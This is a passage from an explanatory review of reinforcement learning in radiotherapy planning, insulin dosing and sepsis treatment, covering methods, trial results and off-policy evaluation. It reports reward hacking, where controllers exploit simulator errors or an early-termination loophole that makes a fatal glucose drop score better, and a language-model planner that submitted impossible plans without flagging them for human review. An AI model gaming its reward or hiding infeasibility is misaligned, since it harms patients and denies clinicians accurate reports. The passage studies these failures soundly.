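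The researchers first trained the network to imitate column generation, using 1,254 five-beam plans for 57 patients with prostate cancer. For any state, the network estimates how highly column generation would rate each possible next beam. The search turns these ratings into probabilities and uses them to draw beams until it has five. It then computes the reward and adjusts the probabilities, so that later attempts favour beams that have led to good plans. After 1,000 seconds, it keeps the best set it has found.

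The network's ratings replace the move probabilities in AlphaZero's search formula. AlphaZero also retrains its network on the results of its searches, but the researchers did not do this, so the search for each new patient started from the same network, trained to imitate column generation. They hoped that a more advanced form of RL would later produce one general planner.

They tested the method on 13 other prostate patients, with ten sets of organ weights for each, which made 130 problems. They chose the weights partly at random, so a doctor might not have approved every resulting plan. Three simpler searches show what each part of the method contributed:

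| Search | Average reduction in penalty, compared with column generation |
|---|---|
| Random choice of beams | 0.81% |
| Tree search without the network | 0.67% |
| Network without the tree search | 1.79% |
| Network and tree search together | 2.48% |

Most of the gain came from the network. The tree search helped only when combined with it, and the researchers caution that another search method might have helped as much. Guided tree search took 237 seconds on average to overtake column generation, which needed 360 seconds to finish. That average excludes 28 problems in which at least one of the four searches never beat column generation. The 2.48 per cent figure is for the full 1,000 seconds.

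The doses changed only slightly. As fractions of the prescribed dose, the averages were:

| Measure | Column generation | Guided tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Dose that 98% of the target received | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Mean dose to the rectum | 0.334 | 0.317 |
| Mean dose to the left femoral head (top of the thigh bone) | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Mean dose to the right femoral head | 0.217 | 0.214 |
| Mean dose to the bladder | 0.204 | 0.207 |

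For a prescription of 70 Gy, the rectum would receive 1.2 Gy less and the bladder 0.2 Gy more. Column generation also fitted the high-dose region more closely to the target and spilled less dose outside it. The tree search plans had a lower penalty but were not better on every measure a clinician might check.

### Agents that adjust plans

Many later RL planners instead learn to adjust the optimiser's settings. A human planner does this by running the optimiser, checking the doses, changing a weight and running it again, often many times. The RL agent's state is usually a set of curves that show how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. Its actions raise or lower a weight or a dose limit, and its reward is the improvement in the plan's score.

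Abrar, Jia and Chi (2025), in *New Insights into Automatic Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy*, cite AlphaGo Zero as a precedent for an agent that learns a strategy for a whole sequence of moves. They trained an agent with 18 possible actions on a single prostate patient, then tested six versions from different stages of training on 39 cases. All six reached similarly high scores, but the most efficient needed 12 or 13 adjustments and the least efficient needed 22. One patient may have been enough because the agent mainly has to learn how the software responds to its controls, which probably varies little between prostate cases.

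Head and neck tumours are harder to plan for because they often lie against several critical organs. *Human-like intelligent automatic treatment planning of head and neck cancer radiation therapy* (Gao, Park and Jia, 2024) extended an earlier prostate planner to these cases. According to Madondo and colleagues, Gao's team fixed most of the 141 planning parameters by hand and let the agent adjust eight. *Developing Intelligent Reinforcement Learning Bots for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, 2026) describes an agent that works inside a clinical planning system and finishes a head and neck plan in 12.4 minutes on average, without human help.

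Other agents choose the treatment machine's settings directly. Shaffer, Mudireddy and St‐Aubin (2026), in *A tandem reinforcement learning framework for localized prostate cancer treatment planning*, trained two networks for a machine that circles the patient. One network positions the metal leaves that shape the beam, and the other sets the amount of radiation at each of 172 points on the circle. After training on 70 patients, the networks produced plans for 20 new patients in 6.3 seconds each, not counting data preparation. Every plan met the clinical limits in the reward, and the mean dose to the rectum was 13.0 Gy, against 14.0 Gy in plans from commercial software. The reward did not include the femoral heads, and the right one received 9.9 Gy, against 8.6 Gy in the commercial plans.

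RL is not necessarily the best way to improve a treatment plan, even when software can compute the plan's score. In *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second*, Arberet, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that RL planners are slow and that setting the machine one point at a time may miss the best overall plan. The researchers, who work for the equipment makers Siemens Healthineers and Varian, instead trained a network on more than 10,000 existing prostate plans. It can calculate how a small change in a beam would alter the dose instead of finding out by trial and error. This isn't possible in chess, because a player can't change a move slightly and measure a slight change in the result. On 62 validation cases, the network's plans were no worse than those of Varian's commercial software, within margins set by the researchers.

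### Clinical use

The RL planner that has come closest to routine use is probably the one in *Implementation and evaluation of an intelligent automatic treatment planning robot* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The team installed it in a clinical planning system, and it came third in a planning competition with 142.1 points out of 150, against a median of 134.6. On 36 prostate cases that the hospital had already treated, its plans scored about the same as the human ones. Shaffer and colleagues can't yet deliver their plans to patients, because the clinical software for their machine doesn't accept outside plans. As of late 2026, there appears to be no prospective trial in which patients receive an RL planner's plans and researchers follow the results.

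Some hospitals treat patients with plans made by other kinds of AI. At the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, a system adapts high-quality past plans to each new patient. In a preliminary study, experts preferred its plans or judged them equal to the human ones in 88 per cent of cases, according to UHN Research's *AI Treatment Plans Used in Patients*. Such use was still rare in 2021, according to Clinical Research News' *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*. Chow (2026) considers planning aids based on past cases mature, but fully automated planning less developed. *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* (van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 per cent of the plans from a fully automated workflow, also without RL, met every clinical goal.

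### A score that clinicians can dispute

Madondo and colleagues rated plans for eight patients with head-and-neck cancer on a 150-point scale. Their best RL agents averaged 141.5 points, compared with 136.3 for a human planner. The agents had trained to maximise their scores on this scale, which gave them an advantage if the human was also considering things it doesn't measure.

For two of the patients, the agent's plan scored higher than the human's but did worse on an important measure. For one, the agent's plan scored 137.9 against the human's 130.9. It cut the mean dose to the right parotid, a salivary gland, from 34.6 to 23.9 Gy, but raised the highest dose to the spinal cord from 37.6 to 40.6 Gy, when the goal was at most 30. For the other, the agent nearly halved the dose to a different salivary gland, but only 97.5 per cent of one target region received its full dose, just under the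 goal of 98 per cent, whereas the human plan had reached 99.1. A clinician could reasonably reject either trade-off. Yang partly addresses this problem by giving the agent the clinician's preference for sparing the parotids as an input, so that it can adapt its plan.

Sometimes no plan can meet all the goals. Suppose 50 voxels belong to both the target and the jawbone, and the goals allow ten underdosed target voxels and 20 overdosed jawbone voxels. Each shared voxel must be either underdosed for the target or overdosed for the jawbone, so at least 20 will exceed what the goals allow. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) tested language-model planners on requests of this kind. One agent made the right decision in 92.1 per cent of cases overall, but sent the impossible overlap requests to a human in only 5 of 20 attempts. In the other 15, it submitted a plan with a list of unmet goals, without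 flagging the request as impossible.

Nusrat and Thind also examined 39 runs of SAGE, a language-model planner for radiosurgery. In four runs, SAGE failed to meet one goal in all ten attempts. It correctly identified the failing goal each time, but its instructions gave it no way to stop and ask for review. The RL agents of Madondo and colleagues and of Abrar and colleagues similarly have no way to do this, because they can only adjust the plan.

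### Changing bodies and local habits

Over weeks of treatment, tumours shrink or grow and patients lose weight, whereas a chessboard changes only when a player moves. These changes matter most for proton beams, which release most of their energy at a particular depth. A change in the tissue along the beam's path can move that depth into a healthy organ. Making a new plan by hand typically takes several days.

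Madondo and colleagues therefore trained a separate agent for each patient, using the first scan and two altered copies in which the tumour regions were 2 mm larger or 3 mm smaller at the edge. They then tested the agents on real scans from later in the treatment. On the first later scan, the personal agents averaged 141.5 points, against 139.2 for agents trained on ten other patients. On the second, available for only five patients, the gap was wider, at 139.2 against 134.5. The result suggests that training on a patient's own anatomy helps even after that anatomy has changed, although the simulated changes left out weight loss and the sample was very small.

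Chow warns that planning systems trained on past plans may reproduce one hospital's practice and work less well elsewhere. RL depends less on past plans, but its reward can still reflect local practice. Madondo and colleagues built their scale partly from their own institution's guidelines, and Shaffer and colleagues took their dose limits from the criteria used for the reference plans.

### From a better plan to a better outcome

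Unlike a higher score in a game, a lower dose to an organ is valuable only if it spares the patient some harm. Madondo and colleagues cite studies suggesting that each gray less to the parotid glands lowers the risk of dry mouth by about 4 per cent. By that estimate, the first patient's plan would have brought a real benefit, but that patient had already been treated under a different plan.

Proton therapy shows why the estimate needs testing. Protons can spare organs beyond the tumour, so in theory they often have an advantage over X-rays. The TORPEdO trial, reported in ASTRO's *IMRT matches proton therapy in patient-reported outcomes* (2025), randomly assigned people with throat cancer to protons or modern X-ray treatment. After a year, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in quality of life, swallowing or dependence on feeding tubes.

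PARTIQoL, a randomised trial with 450 prostate patients, had a similar result. Bowel function after two years did not differ between the proton and X-ray groups. The ASCO Post's *Proton therapy and intensity-modulated radiation therapy for localized prostate cancer* reports that 93.4 per cent of the proton group and 93.7 per cent of the X-ray group were free of tumour progression after five years. By contrast, *Long-Term Patient-Reported Bowel and Urinary Quality of Life*, a non-randomised study, had found better bowel function after protons. Its researchers acknowledge that chance or differences between the two groups of patients could explain this.

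These trials show that a better computed dose may not lead to a benefit that patients notice. They compared types of radiation, and both groups did well, so they don't show that better planning is useless. RL plans and human plans often differ by an average of only one or two gray per organ, and a trial might need many patients to detect any benefit. Jason Efstathiou, who led PARTIQoL, told ASTRO that researchers commonly run randomised trials for new drugs, but not necessarily for new technologies.

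## Insulin dosing learned from simulators and patient records

Nobody can predict exactly how a person's blood glucose will respond to a dose of insulin, but a sensor shows the response within hours, whereas it may take years to learn whether a better radiotherapy plan helped the patient, even though software computes the radiation dose very precisely.

Insulin is a hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none and have to inject it or wear a pump. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, and many patients eventually need injections too. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages blood vessels over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to a coma the same day. The usual target for blood glucose is 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and most studies report the *time in range*,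 the share of the day a patient spends within it.

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, and each extra unit lowers her glucose by 2 mmol/L. Before dinner her glucose is 12, and she wants to bring it down to 8. She expects to eat 60 g, so she takes six units for the meal and two for the high reading. If she eats only 40 g, the two extra units bring her down to about 4, barely above the lower limit. Her needs also change with exercise, illness and the time of day, and some of the insulin from lunch may still be working. Her sensor measures only glucose, so the problem is partially observable.

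An *artificial pancreas* is a pump that adjusts insulin automatically from sensor readings. The established control method is model predictive control, which uses a model of the patient's metabolism to forecast glucose under different dosing plans. The controller gives the first dose of the best plan, then forecasts again at the next reading. Researchers who want to replace this method with RL need somewhere to train their algorithms, and diabetes has an unusually good simulator.

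### The UVA/Padova simulator

The Universities of Virginia and Padova developed a program that simulates people with type 1 diabetes. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists its four parts: a patient, a glucose sensor with realistic errors, a controller that chooses the insulin, and a pump. The patient is a set of equations for how food passes through the stomach and gut, how insulin enters the blood from under the skin, and how food and insulin change blood glucose. Researchers use their own controller and see how it affects the simulated patient.

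The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers created them by drawing values such as insulin sensitivity from the ranges found in real patients. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas controllers, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. A team can therefore skip animal trials, but it still has to run a trial with people.

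The developers have corrected the simulator more than once. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains that the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia. In 2013 they changed the effect of insulin at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too far. Both versions still gave the same response to the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner, although real people's sensitivity to insulin varies over the day. A 2017 version added this variation, and *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that its daily glucose curves closely match real sensor data. However, *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version with 33 virtual patients and no daily variation, and acknowledges that this limits its conclusions about days with several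 meals.

The standard model leaves out exercise, illness and stress. Some researchers have built separate virtual patients who exercise, because activity can make an ordinary insulin dose too large. Meals are easier to add, but the researcher has to decide when the virtual patients eat, how much, and how often they misjudge the amount. Testing a controller only on perfectly reported meals doesn't show how it performs when a patient reports 60 g of carbohydrate but eats 40 g.

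### Controllers trained on virtual patients

*Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained and tested RL controllers in the simulator. One controller gave only insulin, and another could also give glucagon. The comparison was a standard regimen of background and mealtime insulin, with a pump that stopped delivery when glucose was low. The average time in range, in per cent, was:

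| Virtual patients | Standard regimen | RL with insulin | RL with insulin and glucagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 adults | 77.6 | 80.9 | 85.6 |
| 10 adolescents | 55.5 | 65.9 | 78.8 |

With insulin alone, RL gave the adults about 48 more minutes in range per day and the adolescents two and a half hours more. Adding glucagon brought a further gain, larger than the first in both groups, probably because it let the controller undo an excessive dose. The standard regimen was also a fairly weak baseline compared with model predictive control, which adjusts insulin throughout the day.

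*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) used the simulator to generate records for offline RL, then tested the finished policies on the virtual patients. With real records, the researchers would have had to rely on off-policy evaluation, which they considered unverified. Children saw the largest improvement, according to the University of Bristol's *Machine-learning method used for self-driving cars could improve lives*.

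Later controllers focus more on safety. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, guide the program towards safe doses and correct unsafe ones before delivery. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, model the patient with a neural network, use that model to search for a good sequence of doses, and keep the chosen dose within fixed bounds. They use RL only in an exploratory variant, to suggest doses for the search to consider. They also warn that a good average can hide hypoglycaemia in vulnerable patients. For example, if nine virtual patients never fall below 3.9 mmol/L and a tenth spends 20 per cent of the day below it, the average is only 2 per cent.

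### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Programs that learn from fixed patient records tend to pick actions whose value they have overestimated. Similarly, programs trained in a simulator tend to pick policies whose mistakes do less harm in the simulator than they would in real patients.

The underestimate of hypoglycaemia in the 2008 version could have had this effect. In an invented example, a controller chooses between four and six units at dinner. The reward is the number of hours in range overnight, minus 20 if glucose goes dangerously low. Four units give eight hours in range and cause a low on 2 per cent of nights, so they are worth 8 − 0.02 × 20 = 7.6. Six units give nine hours, and the simulator predicts lows on 3 per cent of nights, so they are worth 8.4. If the real figure is 10 per cent, six units are actually worth 7.0, which is less than four units. The controller still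 learns to give six, because that raises its score in the simulator, and real patients do worse. Testing it on new virtual patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because they share the same error.

A program can also exploit the rules of the simulation. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) ran the simulator in ten-minute steps, for episodes of 48 hours (288 steps) that ended early if glucose fell below 0.6 or rose above 33.3 mmol/L. Suppose each step outside the target range scored −1 and each step inside it scored 0. A controller that left glucose too high for the whole episode would score −288, while one that drove it to a fatal level within three hours would score only −18, because the episode would stop there. To prevent this, the researchers gave positive rewards for glucose in the target range and subtracted 10,000 for an episode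 that ended early.

The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient, because hospital trials class anything below 2.2 as severe hypoglycaemia and a real patient could be unconscious well before glucose fell to 0.6. Only the reward discourages the controller from letting a virtual patient's glucose fall that low, so the designers have to set the reward correctly at levels where the simulator may be least accurate.

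### RL-DITR: a patient model learned from records

A team in China learned a model of patients from hospital records instead of writing equations for the body. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes their system, RL-DITR. They developed and tested it on records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment at two Shanghai hospitals between 2013 and 2021. They divided each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime.

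RL-DITR's *patient model* computes a hidden state from a patient's history, which includes glucose readings, insulin doses, laboratory tests and symptoms from the doctors' notes. Given a dose, it predicts the next hidden state and the reward. MuZero learns a model of a game in much the same way, but the patient model also has to predict the glucose reading.

A *policy model* then trains with the patient model. It proposes a dose between 1 and 40 units, receives the predicted state and reward, and proposes the next dose. The reward for each reading lies between −1 and 1, and every reading below 3.9 mmol/L scores −1. The penalty strongly discourages lows, but it is the same for a reading of 3.8 as for a life-threatening 1.8.

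To plan the next day, RL-DITR looks seven steps ahead and keeps the ten most promising sequences of doses at each step. It scores a sequence as

v = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + … + γ⁶ · r₆ + γ⁷ · V(s₇)

where r₀ to r₆ are the predicted rewards, V(s₇) is the estimated value of the patient's state at the end, and γ is 0.9. Suppose one plan earns 0.8 at every step. Another earns 0.9 at the first six but causes a low at the seventh, which scores −1. Leaving out the final term, the first plan is worth 4.17 and the second 3.69. A program that looked only at the next reading would choose the second.

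The policy model learns from the rewards that followed doctors' doses in the records, the rewards that the patient model predicts for the policy model's own doses, and a penalty for departing from the doctor's dose. The penalty keeps it away from doses for which the records contain little evidence, but it also means that RL-DITR partly imitates doctors.

The policy needed some restraint of this kind because the patient model is not very accurate. Its next-day predictions were wrong by 2.13 mmol/L on average, and by 2.28 mmol/L at a hospital outside the training data, while the target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide. If the model predicts 5.5 and the true value is 2.13 lower, the patient is at about 3.4, which is hypoglycaemia. A policy free to maximise predicted reward could exploit errors this large, as it could exploit errors in a handwritten simulator.

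### Comparison with doctors

On past cases, RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average, a smaller difference than for several programs trained only to imitate doctors. RL-DITR therefore reproduces usual practice well, but this comparison can't show that RL improved on it, because a better dose than the doctor's would count as an error.

Wang and colleagues also asked 15 doctors to choose doses for 40 past patients, and a panel of three specialists to set reference doses without knowing whose plan was whose. The average differences from the panel's doses were:

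| Who chose the dose | Difference from the panel (units) |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors (1–3 years' experience) | 1.46 |
| Intermediate doctors (4–7 years) | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Senior doctors (8–20 years) | 0.95 |

For patients at another hospital, the panel compared RL-DITR's plans with those the patients had received. It preferred the program's plans in 64.2 per cent of comparisons, and in 65.8 per cent when it repeated the review at least two weeks later. The specialists all worked at Zhongshan Hospital, which had also supplied records used to train the program, so they may have preferred some of its plans because they resembled that hospital's usual practice. No patient in these comparisons received the program's doses.

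### The trial with 16 patients

Sixteen inpatients at Zhongshan Hospital received the system's insulin dose recommendations for up to five days each between June and October 2022. A doctor reviewed every recommendation and accepted 90.2 per cent. Between the first and last 24 hours, the patients' average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time they spent in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent. They spent 1.2 per cent of the first day and 1.3 per cent of the last below 3.9 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia.

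The trial had no control group, and patients who enter hospital to get their glucose under control usually improve. When planning the trial, the team had assumed that average glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 once clinicians adjusted the insulin, and it fell by the same amount in RL-DITR's patients.

An earlier program at the same hospital makes it even harder to credit RL for RL-DITR's results. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes iNCDSS, which learned without RL to predict doses from the records of 3,275 patients. In a trial with no control group, 23 inpatients' glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L over about a week, and their time below 3.9 mmol/L fell from 1.1 to 0.5 per cent. The two trials treated different patients for different periods, so we can't tell from them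 which program is better, but an improvement like RL-DITR's doesn't require RL.

### The randomised trials

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial from this group of researchers, which tested iNCDSS. The trial's *Study protocol* describes software built with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to mimic senior specialists. The paper shares several authors with the RL-DITR study, but the trial was not a sequel to it, and recruitment began in October 2021, before the RL-DITR trial.

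Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three Shanghai hospitals to doses from iNCDSS or from specialists with more than ten years' experience. Doctors checked the software's recommendations each morning and accepted 752 of 760. Over five days, sensors that neither the doctors nor the patients could consult recorded the following averages:

| Glucose (mmol/L) | iNCDSS | Senior doctors |
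|---|---|---|
| Above 13.9 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 10.1 to 13.9 | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| 3.9 to 10.0 (target) | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| 3.0 to 3.9 | 3.3% | 3.1% |

The typical patient in either group spent no time below 3.0, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial was designed to show that time in range with iNCDSS was no more than 6 percentage points lower than with the doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of iNCDSS, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The software met the trial's criterion, but the result is also compatible with no difference.

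This is good evidence that a program can match experienced specialists for a few days under supervision, which it did by copying them. As of late 2026, no randomised trial of RL-DITR appears to have been published. Zhongshan Hospital is leading a further trial intended to compare an AI dosing system with doctors in 140 patients on general wards, but the DecenTrialz entry, *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, doesn't name the method.

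*A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues) tested a program that sets the insulin dose before each meal from sensor readings. According to the trial registry ISRCTN, the program learns to predict a patient's glucose after meals, then chooses a dose by weighing the risks of high and low glucose differently. This resembles RL-DITR's planning, but the program has no policy trained by RL. *Efficacy and Safety of an Intelligent Insulin-Dosing Decision Support System*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a completed Sun Yat-sen University trial with 140 outpatients. The software in that trial starts from clinical guidelines and adjusts the dose to the patient's readings.

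Automatic pumps have stronger evidence than any of these programs. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a randomized trial of 319 people, who used either a commercial automatic pump or their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months, had fallen by 0.9 percentage points with the pump and 0.3 without it. Time in range rose from 48 to 64 per cent in the pump group, or almost four more hours a day. The control patients had sensors too, so the benefit probably came from frequent automatic adjustment of the dose. An RL controller would have to improve on these pumps.

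Trials of artificial pancreases have tested neural networks, but mainly as a way to run existing control methods with less computation. In a small crossover trial, in which each patient used both systems, a neural network kept glucose in the target range 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for model predictive control. Glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L for 1.9 per cent of the time with the network and 1.8 per cent with model predictive control. The network needed a sixth of the computation. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* suggests that machine learning may for now make proven controllers more efficient instead of replacing them.

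A randomised crossover trial that was under way in 2025 directly tests RL in 16 adults with type 1 diabetes. It compares an existing controller, AIDANET, with a version that adds an RL-trained component for one-off insulin doses. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, last updated in May 2025, gave July as the completion date. Even a clear success would apply to only one component of a controller and very few people.

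*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) covers seven randomised trials that met its criteria in a search up to July 2026, including the iNCDSS trial. None reported an increase in severe hypoglycaemia. The systems ranged from dose calculators to a conversational assistant, and the review does not list RL among them.

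### Why insulin dosing got further

RL has still come closer to clinical use in insulin dosing than in most of medicine, partly because feedback is frequent. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. RL-DITR used only seven a day, but even that is far more than the man with high blood pressure provides at a visit every three months.

The effect of a dose also appears quickly. Most of a mealtime dose has acted before the next meal, so a program can connect the dose with its result, and researchers can compare time in range within a week. This also helps with safety, because a doctor can see a bad trend and change the next dose. A five-day trial is too short to show whether patients later have fewer heart attacks or less kidney damage, but doctors already accept glucose as a guide to treatment.

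An insulin dose is a single number, so designers can put a hard limit on it. RL-DITR's limit of 40 units is loose. Patients in the iNCDSS trial typically received around 30 units a day, so a single injection of 40 could be dangerous for many of them. A tighter limit could restrict how much each dose changes from the last. One of the conventional rules that Wang and colleagues used for comparison changes the long-acting dose by 20 per cent a day, or four units for a patient taking 20. In the trial, the doctor's approval and the training penalty for unusual doses probably did more to protect patients than the 40-unit limit.

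The hospital setting also removed much of what makes insulin hard to dose. Patients in the RL-DITR trial ate standard meals at regular times, had no scheduled exercise and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. The trial excluded people with acute complications or planned surgery. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a version used outside hospital would have to account for diet and physical activity. They checked that RL-DITR could produce recommendations from the records of 27 outpatients, but did not use it to treat anyone at home, where patients choose their own meals and no doctor reviews the dose twice a day.

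## Sepsis treatment learned from intensive-care records

Sepsis has become the best-known test of offline RL in medicine. Researchers have learned policies from intensive-care records because they have no simulator as good as the virtual patients used in insulin research. They may also wait weeks to learn whether a patient has survived, whereas insulin researchers can watch a sensor respond to each dose.

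In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. There were an estimated 48.9 million cases and about 11 million deaths in 2017, according to *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors give antibiotics for the infection, fluids through a vein and, if necessary, vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In the traditional approach described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. They give fluid until it stops helping, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg), and start a vasopressor if the pressure is still too low. More than 40 per cent of patients who reach this stage, called septic shock, die in hospital.

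Both treatments can do harm. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, and vasopressors can have lasting effects on the heart and circulation. Doctors have to reconsider the doses every few hours, and they don't agree on the best balance. Because they disagree, the records show what happened to similar patients under different treatments, which helps offline RL.

### The AI Clinician

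In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program that had learned doses from the MIMIC-III database. They used 17,083 admissions to the intensive-care units of one Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, they took 48 variables, such as heart rate, laboratory results and age, and summarised them in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis.

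A clustering algorithm then sorted the four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. Death and discharge were two further states. For the actions, the team divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 combinations:

| Level | Fluid over four hours (ml) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
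| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | More than 530 | More than 0.45 |

The team estimated T(s′|s,a) by counting moves between states in the records. If doctors gave a certain combination to patients in one state 200 times, and in 30 of those cases the patient was in a second state four hours later, the estimated chance of that move is 0.15. The researchers discarded moves that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program could choose only among treatments doctors gave fairly often. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards, and γ was 0.99.

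The program used policy iteration, a much older method than AlphaZero's, because there were so few states that it didn't need a neural network or tree search. Policy iteration starts from a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. It then switches to the highest-value action in each state, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The result is the best possible policy for the table of counted moves, but its quality is limited by the table's accuracy.

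Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their program from different clusterings and chose the one with the highest estimated value on Boston patients left out of the training. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and that of the program's policy at 84.5. The program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 per cent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the program recommended.

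According to the news report *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, the program's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98 per cent of the time. But nobody had treated a patient with the program, so every figure depended on how the team used the records to judge a policy that the doctors hadn't followed.

### Importance sampling

The main method was *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. Suppose H is a patient's full history and R(H) the total reward at the end. The probability of that history under the new policy π_e is

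P_e(H) = p(s₀) · Π_t π_e(a_t|s_t) · T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

where p(s₀) is the chance of starting in the first state and Π_t multiplies the terms for every step. Under the doctors' policy π_b, the probability is the same except that π_b replaces π_e. If we divide the first by the second, p and T cancel, which leaves

w(H) = Π_t [ π_e(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t) ]

The average of w(H) · R(H) over all recorded patients is an estimate of the new policy's value. Because T cancels, the method needs no simulator or model of how patients respond, which makes it attractive in medicine. But it does need the probability of each choice the doctors made, and a state that includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

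Suppose the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, and a patient received the recommended dose at three consecutive steps. If doctors choose those doses 50, 25 and 20 per cent of the time, the ratios are 2, 4 and 5, which multiply to give the patient a weight of 40. Doctors would give that sequence to only one patient in 40, so each such patient has to represent 40. If the doctor departs from the policy even once, the ratio for that step is zero, which makes the patient's weight zero.

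The estimate becomes unreliable over longer sequences. If doctors match a new policy 30 per cent of the time at each of ten steps, the chance of a match throughout is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A database of 10,000 patients would hold 0.06 such patients on average. Most databases of that size would contain none, and the estimate would be zero. If one did contain such a patient, and the patient survived, a weight of about 169,000 would put the value of the policy at about 1,700, on a scale that ends at 100. The 30 per cent figure is plausible, since doctors in the AI Clinician's test gave close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36 per cent of the time.

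*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes, but if only one patient has a large weight, the estimate mostly reflects that patient's outcome. Komorowski and colleagues used this version. For the evaluation, they also had the policy take the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and spread the other 1 per cent over the alternatives, so that no weight was exactly zero. But if the 1 per cent is divided equally among the 24 alternatives, a mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common dose would.

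### How few patients count

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues measured how many patients still count towards the estimate after this weighting. Three members of the AI Clinician team, including Komorowski, were co-authors. They used the same database, 750 clusters and a grid of 25 actions, and set aside 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of these patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate depended on a few people with unusually short stays. Only 167 patients had a weight above zero even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action.

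The researchers then compared the learned policy with the doctors' own, random doses and no treatment. One estimator, which combined importance sampling with a model of the patients, tended to give the learned policy the highest value. But the estimate from the model alone was far too high, at about 70, which would require that nobody died and that stays were about half as long. With weighted importance sampling alone, the learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared, and no treatment seemed to be the best of the four policies.

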